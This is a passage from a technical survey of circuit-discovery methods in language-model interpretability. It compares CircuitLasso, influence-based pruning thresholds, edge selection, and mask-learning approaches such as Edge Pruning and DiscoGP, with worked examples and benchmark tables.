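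The faithfulness score is also a weaker test of the edges than it seems. The procedure Arora and colleagues describe removes a neuron once it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, then mean-ablates the removed neurons. Deleting an edge between two neurons that both remain in the circuit therefore doesn't change the score. The result supports RelP as a way to choose connected neurons, but it is weaker evidence about whether each edge belongs in the circuit.

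### CircuitLasso: regression without backward passes

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that finds edges without computing gradients through the model. It records activations on many prompts, then uses linear regression to predict each unit's activation from those of the units before it. An edge connects an earlier unit to a later one if the regression gives the earlier unit a nonzero coefficient.

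Ordinary regression would give nearly every unit a small coefficient. The Lasso adds a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most of them to exactly zero:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \; \lVert X - A^\top X \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1.$$

$X$ holds the activations, with one row per unit and one column per prompt, and $A$ holds the edge weights. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser graph. Yin and colleagues fix at zero the entries of $A$ for edges from later to earlier parts of the model, so the graph can't contain cycles.

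#### What the regression costs

For $M$ prompts and $L$ places in the model with $d$ units each, the cost is

$$O\!\left(\frac{M\,L(L-1)\,d^2}{2\sqrt{\epsilon}}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far the solution may be from the optimum. The formula follows from counting. The regression for place $\ell$ has $(\ell - 1)d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, so all the regressions together have $d^2 L(L-1)/2$ coefficients. Each step of the solver handles every coefficient for every prompt, and it needs on the order of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ steps.

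CircuitLasso replaces backward passes with arithmetic that takes less compute, but it keeps the large table of edges. The compute it needs still grows quadratically with the number of units. In a study of GPT-2 small with 32,768 SAE features per layer, each pair of neighbouring layers has 1.07 billion possible coefficients.

Yin and colleagues also derive when their method takes less compute than EAP-IG, a version of EAP with integrated gradients. For prompts much shorter than the model's width, the condition is

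$$n_\text{token} > \frac{L(L-1)}{24\,S\,(2+f)\sqrt{\epsilon}},$$

with $S$ layers and MLP blocks $f$ times as wide as the residual stream. For GPT-2 small with 24 places (the attention and MLP outputs of 12 layers), $f = 4$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, this comes to about 32 tokens. The figure is only a guide, because the cost formulas leave out constant factors. The derivation also charges EAP-IG for two forward passes and one backward pass, which is the cost of plain EAP. Integrated gradients repeat the passes at every step, so CircuitLasso should come out ahead on shorter prompts too.

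#### Accuracy and running time

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Yin and colleagues tested each method on 16 of its main synthetic cases and the name-prediction task, and counted the edges the method wrongly added or missed.

| Method | Mean number of wrong edges | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
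| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 s |

The linear version is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. The nonlinear version makes slightly fewer errors but loses the speed advantage. Yin and colleagues leave out RelP because they assume it takes as long as EAP-IG. But RelP needs only one backward pass, so its running time should be closer to EAP's, and the linear version's speed advantage over RelP should be closer to twofold.

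Missed edges make up 81% of the errors for linear CircuitLasso, 75% for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP. CircuitLasso missed 1.90 edges per case and wrongly added 0.44, while EAP-IG missed 1.65 and wrongly added 0.54. Most of the synthetic circuits appear to have only two to eight edges, so a method that misses nearly two of them loses a large part of the mechanism.

The advantage was greater in an experiment on removing gender bias from a classifier that predicts professions. CircuitLasso was 7 to 8.5 times as fast as the method of Marks and colleagues on three models with up to 9 billion parameters. But this task only required ranking the features of a single layer, so the result doesn't show how quickly CircuitLasso finds edges.

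#### Dependence without intervention

A regression coefficient shows that two activations vary together after accounting for the other inputs, but not that changing one would change the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

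Correlated features also cause the opposite error. When two features carry nearly the same information, the Lasso tends to keep one and set the other to zero, even if the model uses both. The GPT-2 study had 8,551 sentences for 32,768 features per layer, so the data alone can't separate all the features. It also averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of a sentence, which removes any record of where information moved.

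Yin and colleagues describe the result as a "dependency skeleton", whose weights are used to rank edges, and don't claim to measure causal effects. Patching the surviving edges, which takes one forward pass per edge for each prompt, would test which of them are causal but wouldn't recover the edges that the regression missed.

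## Cut the graph with thresholds

After scoring every node and edge, researchers delete those that fall below a chosen cutoff. Four kinds of cutoff are common, and they can produce quite different circuits from the same scores. The differences grow at finer granularities, where many small units may share an effect that a coarser graph assigns to one unit.

### Four rules

| Rule | What stays in the graph | Example |
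|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | Everything whose absolute score exceeds a set value | 0.1 for nodes (Marks and colleagues) |
| Top $k$ | The $k$ highest scores | 1,000 neurons (Arora and colleagues) |
| Cutoff relative to the output | Everything that supplies at least a set fraction of the output | 0.005 (Arora and colleagues) |
| Share of cumulative influence | The highest-ranked items that together supply a set share of all influence | 80% for nodes, 98% for edges (Ameisen and colleagues) |

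A fixed cutoff is the simplest rule, but its strictness depends on the scale of the metric. If swapping the subject's number changes the metric by 5, a cutoff of 0.1 keeps nodes that account for at least 2% of that change. On a task where the total change is only 0.5, the same cutoff keeps only nodes that account for at least 20%.

Taking the top $k$ avoids the problem of scale and gives every circuit the same size, which makes scoring methods easier to compare. But $k$ stays the same whether a prompt involves 50 important neurons or 5,000.

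Arora and colleagues use the relative cutoff to trace single prompts. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their metric is the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron stays if its RelP score is at least 0.005 times that sum. If the five logits add up to 100, a neuron needs a score of at least 0.5. 257 neurons passed, and the researchers then picked out by hand 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful.

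More than 200 neurons can each score at least 0.005 of the output, even though 200 separate shares of that size would add up to all of it. This is possible because the same contribution counts at every neuron along its path, and because negative scores offset some of the positive ones. The rule uses signed scores, so it also deletes any neuron that lowers the five logits, however strongly. The fixed cutoff of Marks and colleagues uses absolute values, so it keeps such nodes.

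When the threshold is a share of cumulative influence, the graph is small if a few nodes have most of the influence. This rule takes more computation than the others because influence includes indirect paths.

### How influence pruning works

Ameisen and colleagues prune attribution graphs in two stages, first the nodes and then the edges.

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all weights into the same target, so that the incoming edges of each node add up to 1. Store the results in a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, where $\mathbf{A}_{ji}$ is the share of node $j$'s input that comes from node $i$.
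3. Add up the paths of every length: $$\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - I.$$
4. Weight the result by the probability $p_j$ of each output token $j$. The influence of node $i$ is $\sum_j p_j\, \mathbf{S}_{ji}$.
5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep those at the top, up to 80% of the total.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the remaining graph. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, using the probability $p_j$ as the influence of an output node. Keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total.

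In step 3, each entry of $\mathbf{A}^2$ adds up the products of the shares along each two-step path. $\mathbf{A}^3$ does the same for three-step paths. Edges only run forwards through the model, so no path has more steps than the graph has levels, and all higher powers of $\mathbf{A}$ are zero. The inverse therefore gives the exact sum.

Step 4 of the published pseudocode puts the output weights to the right of the matrix, but given the pseudocode's layout of rows and columns, they should be on the left. In the printed order, the calculation would measure how much the output nodes affect the rest of the graph, so every node would get an influence of zero.

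#### A worked example

Suppose a graph has one output, three features (A, B and C) and one token node (E). The edges into the output have weights 3.0 from A, −1.5 from B and 0.5 from C. Their absolute values add up to 5.0, so the normalised weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Feature A gets 0.2 of its input from B and 0.8 from E, while B and C each get all of theirs from E.

| Node | Paths to the output | Influence | Running share of the total |
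|---|---|---|---|
| E | $0.8 \times 0.6$ through A, $0.3$ through B, $0.1$ through C, $0.2 \times 0.6$ through B and then A | 1.00 | 47% |
| A | $0.6$ directly | 0.60 | 75% |
| B | $0.3$ directly, $0.2 \times 0.6$ through A | 0.42 | 95% |
| C | $0.1$ directly | 0.10 | 100% |

The influences add up to 2.12, and adding B takes the cumulative share past 80%. The pseudocode keeps nodes while the cumulative share is at most 0.8, so it keeps only E and A. A rule that keeps the smallest set reaching 80% would also keep B. The one-node difference hardly matters in a graph of hundreds of nodes, but here B supplies 30% of the output's direct input.

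The edge stage of the same pseudocode does keep the item that crosses the line. If E, A and B survive, the output's inputs become 2/3 from A and 1/3 from B after the new normalisation. The five remaining edges have these scores:

- A to the output: 0.67
- E to A: 0.53
- E to B: 0.47
- B to the output: 0.33
- B to A: 0.13

The first four cover 94% of the total, so a 98% threshold keeps the fifth too. After normalisation, the edges into the output add up to 1 again even though C is gone, so the numbers for the edge stage don't include the loss from the node stage.

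Influence also differs from contribution, because step 1 removes the signs. With their signs, the edges into the output sum to $3.0 - 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0$. Keeping only A gives 3.0, which is too high, and keeping A and B gives 1.5, which is too low. A graph that retains 80% of the influence may therefore explain either more or less than 80% of the output.

#### What the matrix step costs

For $n$ nodes, the matrix has $n^2$ entries, and a standard inversion takes on the order of $n^3$ multiplications. With 7,500 nodes, that is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications, roughly as many as a two-billion-parameter model performs in a dozen or so forward passes on a 15-token prompt. Building such a graph takes up to 7,500 backward passes, so the inversion adds little to the total computation.

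More active features require more memory and computation. At 39,000 features, the matrix takes 6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and inverting it takes about $6 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications. The size of the matrix is one reason the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues lets users cap the number of nodes.

The inverse contains the influence of every node on every other node, but pruning requires only the influence on the output. A program can compute that by passing influence backwards from the output, with one multiplication per edge. For 7,500 nodes, this takes at most 28 million multiplications. The full matrix of edges still has to fit in memory, unless the program stores only the nonzero edges.

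### Which nodes are exempt

Followed literally, the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues would delete the output nodes. They have no outgoing edges, so the node stage gives them zero influence and ranks them last. The edge stage then assigns them an influence equal to their probability, which makes sense only if they are still in the graph. A working implementation therefore has to exempt them from node pruning. The pseudocode doesn't exempt token nodes either, so they are ranked with the features and can be pruned.

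Exempting the token nodes can change which features survive. In the example, suppose the threshold is 70% and the rule keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches it. If E is ranked with the features, E and A together cover 75%, so the rule removes B. If E is exempt, the ranking includes only A, B and C, whose influences add up to 1.12. A covers only 54% of that, so B stays. Tokens have high influence because many paths start there, so when they are included in the ranking, they account for part of the 80%.

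Implementations differ, and the documentation can be vague. The PyPI page for a fork of circuit-tracer, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists default thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges but doesn't mention exemptions. It describes the rule as keeping nodes with cumulative influence at or above the threshold. Taken literally, that would keep the least influential nodes, so it presumably means the smallest set of nodes whose cumulative influence reaches the threshold.

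Mazur and colleagues, who trace circuits in image generators, always keep error nodes, including the ones that stand for features they had no budget to expand. If pruning removed these nodes, a reader couldn't tell whether a gap came from the dictionary or from the pruning. They rank input nodes together with the features, but the inputs scored high enough to stay in every graph they report.

### How much cutting removes

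With the default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically get graphs with about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, though the ratios depend on prompt length. Most of the reduction in edges comes from the node stage. Cutting the nodes tenfold cuts the possible node pairs about a hundredfold, which leaves a factor of about five for the edge stage. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

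They put the loss at about 20% of the behaviour explained. This follows almost directly from the 80% threshold, which they describe as very roughly the share of influence on the logits that pruning preserves. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

A graph small enough to read can leave out much of the computation behind a behavior. Marks and colleagues set a relatively high node threshold of 0.1 to limit the number of features they had to label by hand. The resulting circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that only about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb remained when they ablated everything else from layer 2 onwards.

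The 86 nodes still show a plausible mechanism. In one pathway, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundary of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number to the end of the clause. Marks and colleagues report that, on average across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes are enough for most of the behaviour. This circuit's low score shows that a circuit small enough to read may cover much less of the behaviour for some constructions than the average suggests.

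The 0.21 isn't comparable with the 80% influence threshold in attribution graphs. Faithfulness measures what the real model does after ablation, whereas influence is a sum over paths in a linearised graph, so an 80% threshold doesn't imply a faithfulness of 0.8.

#### Smaller savings in image generators

Mazur and colleagues apply the same two thresholds but remove much less. Each of their graphs traces one feature in either the image part or the text part of the model. The table gives median sizes after they merge the nodes for the same feature at different positions.

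| Target feature | Nodes before | Nodes after | Edges before | Edges after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 900 | 310 | 272,805 | 16,297 |
| Text | 1,010 | 493 | 421,750 | 61,240 |

Overall, pruning cuts the number of nodes about 2.4-fold and the number of edges about tenfold. One reason for the smaller reduction is that their search expands only the most influential features, so most weak features never enter the graph as separate nodes. The text graphs stay larger because influence is spread more evenly in the text part, so it takes more features to reach 80%.

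The number of nodes a cumulative threshold keeps also depends on what was in the graph before the cut. When Mazur and colleagues expanded 1,500 features instead of 500, the average pruned graph grew from 317 to 652 nodes at the same 80% threshold. The extra features added to the total influence, so it took more nodes to reach 80% of it.

They also checked how much of the target feature's input the pruned graph accounts for. The edges into the target should add up to its preactivation, apart from a constant. Pruning raised the average error in this sum from 7.9% to 12.4% for image targets and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text targets. These increases are far smaller than 20%, but they cover only the edges into the target, while influence covers every path through the graph. For some targets, pruning reduced the error because the deleted edges happened to offset contributions that were already missing.

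### Effects split below the cutoff

A cutoff applies to one unit at a time, so it treats the same total effect differently depending on how many units share it. Suppose a mechanism has 0.3 of the influence in a graph, and three unrelated features have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. If a single feature carries the mechanism, it ranks first and passes nearly any rule. If 30 neurons carry it with 0.01 each, the result depends on the rule:

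- A fixed cutoff of 0.1 deletes all 30 neurons.
- The top three contain none of them.
- An 80% threshold keeps 10 of them. The three other features supply 0.7, and ten neurons are enough to make up the rest.
- A cutoff at 0.005 of the total keeps all 30, but it would delete them all if 100 neurons shared the same 0.3.

The cumulative rule does better than the fixed cutoff here, but it still loses two-thirds of the mechanism. The 30 neurons have equal scores, so which ten it keeps is arbitrary.

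Arora and colleagues found a large difference of this kind inside a single MLP block. They built agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, first from MLP neurons and then from MLP output coordinates. The circuits built from output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger to perform equally well. The down projection turns each neuron's activation into a vector, which spreads one neuron's effect over thousands of output coordinates. A cutoff that keeps the neuron can delete nearly all of those coordinates.

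This affects comparisons between granularities. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the agreement behaviour in Pythia-70M, but fewer than 100 nodes to explain most of it with dictionary features. Their "neurons" include output coordinates, which puts the neuron circuits at a disadvantage. The feature circuits also benefit from error nodes, each of which bundles a 512-dimensional vector into one node, so effects too small to pass the threshold separately can pass together. Marks and colleagues say that error nodes can't fairly be compared with neurons, and the feature circuits did much worse when they removed the error nodes from the residual stream.

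Splitting by position has the same effect. Mazur and colleagues discard any single-position contribution below 0.001 when they build a graph. An edge combines about five single-position contributions on average in an image graph and three in a text graph. The image graphs lost about 2.5 times as much as the text graphs in absolute terms, which they attribute mainly to the finer split.

#### Separate cutoffs

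One remedy is to rank each kind of unit separately. Mazur and colleagues apply the 80% and 98% thresholds separately to the image and text parts of the model. Text features are concentrated in the early layers and image features dominate the later ones, so a single ranking could delete a whole region of the model that takes part in the circuit. Separate cutoffs prevent this, but they also always keep some features from a part that contributes little. Haider and colleagues instead replace the shared cutoff with learned masks that have a separate sparsity penalty for each granularity.

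Ranking each kind of unit separately doesn't help when units of the same kind share an effect. To detect a shared effect, a method would have to score units in groups, and the groups would have to be known before the cut.

### Influential features can be generic

A feature can have a lot of influence without helping to choose between the answers under study. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Features for the planned noun raised the probability of "an", and ablating them made the model worse at predicting it, but only a small share of the total influence passed through them. Much of the rest probably passed through features that signal the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an". A strict influence threshold could keep those features and delete the ones that decide between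 the two words.

Researchers can reduce this problem by tracing the difference between two logits instead of each logit separately, which the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues supports. If they compare "a" with "an", a feature that raises both logits equally has no direct edge to the output. This method works only when researchers already know which alternatives to compare.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested influence rankings by trying to change a model's answer. Their graph for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B still has 1,182 features after an influence cutoff. They sorted 458 of these into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin", by how each one responds to related prompts. They then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another to see whether the model would name the second state's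 capital.

This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. When Birardi and Paulo instead chose the most influential features, up to the same total influence, it worked for 4.2%. With random features from the same layers, it worked for 0.7%. The figures are best cases, since Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each pair, but the random features had the same advantage.

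The experiment suggests that raising the threshold until only a few dozen features remain is a poor way to make a graph readable, because grouping the features of a larger graph preserved more of what controls the answer. It doesn't show that influence pruning fails, since the grouped features had also passed an influence cutoff.

### Better selection from the same scores

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the scores fixed and changed only how they selected edges. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides standard tasks and models for comparing circuit methods. Their nodes are whole components, and their scores come from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

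The standard selection method is greedy. It starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, then removes nodes that have no connection to the input. This can waste the budget. Suppose the edges into the output score 0.3 from X and 0.2 from Y, and the edges from the input score 0.1 to X and 0.9 to Y. With a budget of two edges, the greedy method picks the two edges into the output, and neither connects to the input. The best choice is the path through Y, which has a total score of 1.1.

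Nikankin and colleagues tried three changes:

- **Bootstrapping.** They drew ten random resamples of the training examples, scored every edge on each, and dropped edges whose scores weren't consistently positive or negative.
- **A minimum share of positive edges.** Ranking by absolute score can fill a circuit with edges that hurt the right answer. They reserved part of the budget for the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value.
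- **Integer linear programming.** An optimiser chooses the set of edges with the highest total score, subject to the budget and to the rule that every node in use stays connected.

The resampling showed that the signs of edge scores can be unreliable even when the nodes are whole components. Among edges with non-negligible scores, 9.1% changed sign between resamples on name prediction in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% did on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The filter for these edges is looser than its stated 95% confidence level because it divides the spread between resamples by the square root of their number. In bootstrapping, that spread is already the estimate of the uncertainty, so with ten resamples the intervals are about three times too narrow.

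The benchmark tests circuits of many sizes and plots faithfulness against size. One measure is the area between this curve and perfect faithfulness, where lower is better. The other is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and it increases as circuits support the right answer more strongly. Nikankin and colleagues combined the optimiser with the minimum share of positive edges for the first measure and with bootstrapping for the second. Each cell in the table gives the result for greedy selection and then for the new method, on the public test sets.

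| Task and model | Distance from the full model (lower is better) | Area under the curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Name prediction, GPT-2 small | 0.0308 → 0.0294 | 2.490 → 2.506 |
| Name prediction, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.0374 → 0.0370 | 2.266 → 2.509 |
| Name prediction, Gemma-2-2B | 0.0658 → 0.0760 | 5.616 → 5.452 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.1846 → 0.1820 | 1.061 → 1.093 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 0.0880 → 0.0907 | 1.877 → 1.915 |
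| Easy science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 0.0458 → 0.0451 | 1.910 → 1.892 |

The new methods did better in four of the six comparisons on each measure, mostly by small margins. The largest gain was 11%, for the area under the curve on name prediction in Qwen-2.5. The paper describes this as improvement across almost all models and tasks, which overstates the results. All four losses involve Gemma-2-2B, the largest model tested. The best share of positive edges varied between tasks, so the method needs tuning for each task.

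The optimiser found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but faithfulness barely improved. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores poorly reflect the edges' true importance. Adding up scores also ignores interactions between edges, so even exact single-edge effects might not identify the best set.

The optimiser soon becomes impractical at finer granularities because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every edge. A graph of the neurons in GPT-2 small would have about $6.2 \times 10^8$ such variables. Nikankin and colleagues had to leave out some of the benchmark's models and tasks because the optimiser required too much compute. Bootstrapping scales better, since ten resamples take about ten times as much scoring at any granularity. Reserving places for positive edges requires only a second sort.

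## Learn masks instead of ranking by score

The methods so far score each node or edge separately and then cut. Mask learning trains the whole selection at once. Each node or edge gets a gate, a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes two values:

$$h_i = m_i\, h_i^\text{current} + (1 - m_i)\, h_i^\text{corr}.$$

$h_i^\text{corr}$ is the node's value on the corrupted input, and $h_i^\text{current}$ is the value it computes from its inputs in the partly corrupted model. A gate at 1 keeps the node's current value, and a gate at 0 patches in the corrupted one. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the gates.

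Training changes all the gates together, so it can find groups of nodes that single-node patching misses. In the earlier example, 18 neurons jointly control a saturated key. With all 18 gates half open, the attention-logit difference falls from 8 to 3.5, where the softmax is 85 times as steep, so every gate gets a useful gradient.

### The loss and the gate

Training balances agreement with the full model against the number of open gates. Haider and colleagues use the loss

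$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\big(\mathcal{L}_\text{KL} + \mathcal{L}_\text{task}\big) + \lambda \sum_i P(m_i > 0).$$

$\mathcal{L}_\text{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. $\mathcal{L}_\text{task}$ penalises the circuit if the right answer doesn't beat the wrong one by a set margin. The last term is the expected number of open gates, rescaled so that it can't exceed 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, closing 1% of the gates is worthwhile if it raises the first two terms by less than 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the limit is about 0.023.

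A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, while a smooth sigmoid gate never quite closes. The usual compromise is the hard concrete gate, which is random during training:

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s = \sigma\big((\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, where $\log\alpha$ is the gate's trainable parameter and $\beta$ is about 0.66.
3. Stretch $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

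At $\log\alpha = 0$, the gate is fully closed 17% of the time, fully open 17% of the time and partly open the rest of the time. At $\log\alpha = -3$, it is fully closed 80% of the time and fully open 1% of the time. These probabilities change smoothly with $\log\alpha$, so gradient descent can lower the expected number of open gates. After training, a threshold sets each gate to either open or closed.

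### Edge Pruning

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) put a gate on every edge between components. Their loss combines the KL divergence with a term that pushes the share of closed gates towards a target that rises during training. They had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge gates alone, so they also gave each node a gate that can close all its outgoing edges at once.

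When learning masks, the number of passes depends on the length of training, not the number of edges. On GPT-2 small, training for 3,000 steps with 32 examples per step processes 96,000 examples. ACDC, the greedy search that tests one edge at a time, could need 6.5 million forward passes for 200 examples. The table compares name-prediction circuits with 96.6% of edges removed, all run on one H100 GPU.

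| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning has an advantage in the table because it trains on the measure reported there, but its circuits also had the best logit differences. On this task, an Edge Pruning circuit with 98.8% of edges removed (roughly 400 left) matched an ACDC circuit with 96.8% removed (roughly 1,000 left).

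The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues tried was CodeLlama-13B, which they tested on evaluating Boolean expressions. They reduced its 3,872,820 edges to 1,041 for prompts with an instruction, and accuracy fell from 82% to 79.25%. They kept 1,464 edges for prompts with worked examples, and accuracy fell from 89.25% to 87.25%. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, and they could interpret only a small part of the result.

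Much of the burden of learning edge masks is memory. In an ordinary transformer, every component in a layer reads the same running sum. With edge gates, each component input needs its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program must store those outputs separately. Before the last layer of GPT-2 small, it has to store 144 vectors per token position instead of one, plus their corrupted counterparts.

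### Why features need gates on nodes

With dictionary features as nodes, the number of edge gates grows with the square of the dictionary size. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries of Li and Subramani would need about 6.7 billion edge gates but only 425,984 node gates. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, requires storing four numbers per gate: its value, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, the edge gates take 107 gigabytes and the node gates 7 megabytes.

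Leaving out inactive features helps less when learning a mask than when building an attribution graph, because the mask is trained on many prompts and needs a gate for every edge that could matter on any of them.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) learns masks that gate single neurons. In the sparse models it studies, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution scores did at every level of task loss.

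### DiscoGP: gates on weights, and zeros in place of corrupted values

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which puts gates on individual weights as well as on edges. A closed gate sets its weight or edge to zero. The loss rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer. It also rewards the complement (everything outside the circuit) for spreading its probability evenly over the possible answers, so training targets completeness directly.

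On name prediction in GPT-2 small, DiscoGP kept 2.03% of edges and 1.79% of weights. The circuit was correct on every test example, and its complement was correct 49.2% of the time, about chance. An ACDC circuit of similar size was correct only 51.6% of the time when Yu and colleagues set the edges outside it to zero.

Replacing removed edges with zeros is a harsh test for ACDC, which chose its edges to work alongside corrupted values. Yu and colleagues argue that corrupted values are too lenient because they are so similar to clean ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.996 on this task. But a good corrupted prompt changes only the detail under study, so high similarity is expected and doesn't show that the answer leaks through. Haider and colleagues worry instead about zeros, which take the model away from its normal operation, so training might assemble a new solution rather than find the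 one the model uses.

Gates on weights also do little to remove neurons, because a neuron stays in the circuit until all its incoming weights are gone.

### Gates from whole blocks down to neurons

Haider and colleagues put gates on nodes at several granularities and train them together. In GPT-2 small, they use 55,465 gates for attention and MLP blocks, attention heads, coordinates inside attention, MLP neurons and MLP output coordinates. Closing a block's gate also closes everything inside the block.

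The table shows the share of each kind of node that the methods removed from GPT-2 small.

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | MLP neurons removed | KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name prediction | EAP | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.447 | 0.000 |
| | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 0.952 |
| | DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 6.687 | 0.931 |
| | Node gates | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 0.958 |
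| Gendered pronouns | EAP | 26.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.148 | 0.903 |
| | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.070 | 0.988 |
| | DiscoGP | 13.9% | 0% | 0% | 5.090 | 0.952 |
| | Node gates | 77.8% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.337 | 0.984 |
| Year ranges | EAP | 21.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.086 | 0.971 |
| | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.044 | 0.970 |
| | DiscoGP | 70.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2.812 | 0.615 |
| | Node gates | 93.8% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 0.992 |

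EAP and Edge Pruning treat each MLP block as one node, so they can remove a neuron only by cutting its whole block. Their zeros for neurons are therefore less informative than the finding that most neurons inside the blocks are unnecessary for these tasks. This means a component circuit includes a lot of irrelevant computation.

Edge Pruning stayed closer to the full model on all three tasks. On name prediction, its KL divergence was 0.169, compared with 0.466 for node gates, although the two circuits were about equally accurate. Accuracy depends only on which of two names has the higher logit, so a circuit can be accurate even if the rest of its output differs from the model's.

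#### Memory and time

| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Node gates | 6,270 MB | 350 s |
| DiscoGP | 17,633 MB | 2,926 s |
| Edge Pruning | 33,354 MB | 2,756 s |
| EAP | 72,794 MB | 21 s |

Node gates save memory because each node mixes its own two values and adds the result to the usual running sum. They used less than a fifth as much memory as Edge Pruning and about a third as much as DiscoGP. EAP's memory figure is high because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset as one batch, so smaller batches would reduce it. The times for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues measured on an H100, so they probably come from their paper rather than a new comparison.

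The saving made it feasible to run the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU. For the name-prediction circuit, pruning removed 91% of that model's heads and 28% of its MLP blocks. For the pronoun circuit, it removed 94.5% of the heads, 41% of the MLP blocks and 81% of the MLP neurons.

#### What node gates leave out

Like node scores, node gates don't show which units exchange information. The name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small has 34 heads and six MLP blocks. If all these components are connected, about 2,000 edges remain, or 6.3% of the edges in the full graph. Edge Pruning keeps 5.2% and specifies which ones.

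Haider and colleagues therefore tried pruning edges after nodes. In a separate run on name prediction, this raised the share of edges removed from 93.4% to 97.1%, but lowered accuracy from 0.984 to 0.961 and took another 1.34 gigabytes. Edge pruning works for components because few remain, but the circuit in the table still has 9,735 MLP neurons, which form about 39 million pairs across layers.

### Screen with attribution, then learn masks

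Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They score all edges with EAP, discard those below a low threshold, and learn gates for the rest. The table gives their results for name prediction in GPT-2 small with about 94% of edges removed. Agreement is how accurately each method recovers the handmade circuit.

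| Method | Agreement | Logit difference | KL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and gave almost the same circuit quality. It also kept four S-Inhibition heads: heads 3 and 9 in layer 7, and heads 6 and 10 in layer 8, counting from zero. In a sentence where John gives Mary a drink, these heads stop later heads from copying "John", the repeated name. Their individual attribution scores are low, and EAP alone lost some of them when it cut the graph to the same size.

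The threshold must be loose because learned gates can't restore an edge that the screen removed. Gu and colleagues didn't tune the threshold, and they tested only one task on one model. They also don't show whether Edge Pruning alone keeps the four heads. If it does, the hybrid's only advantage is speed.

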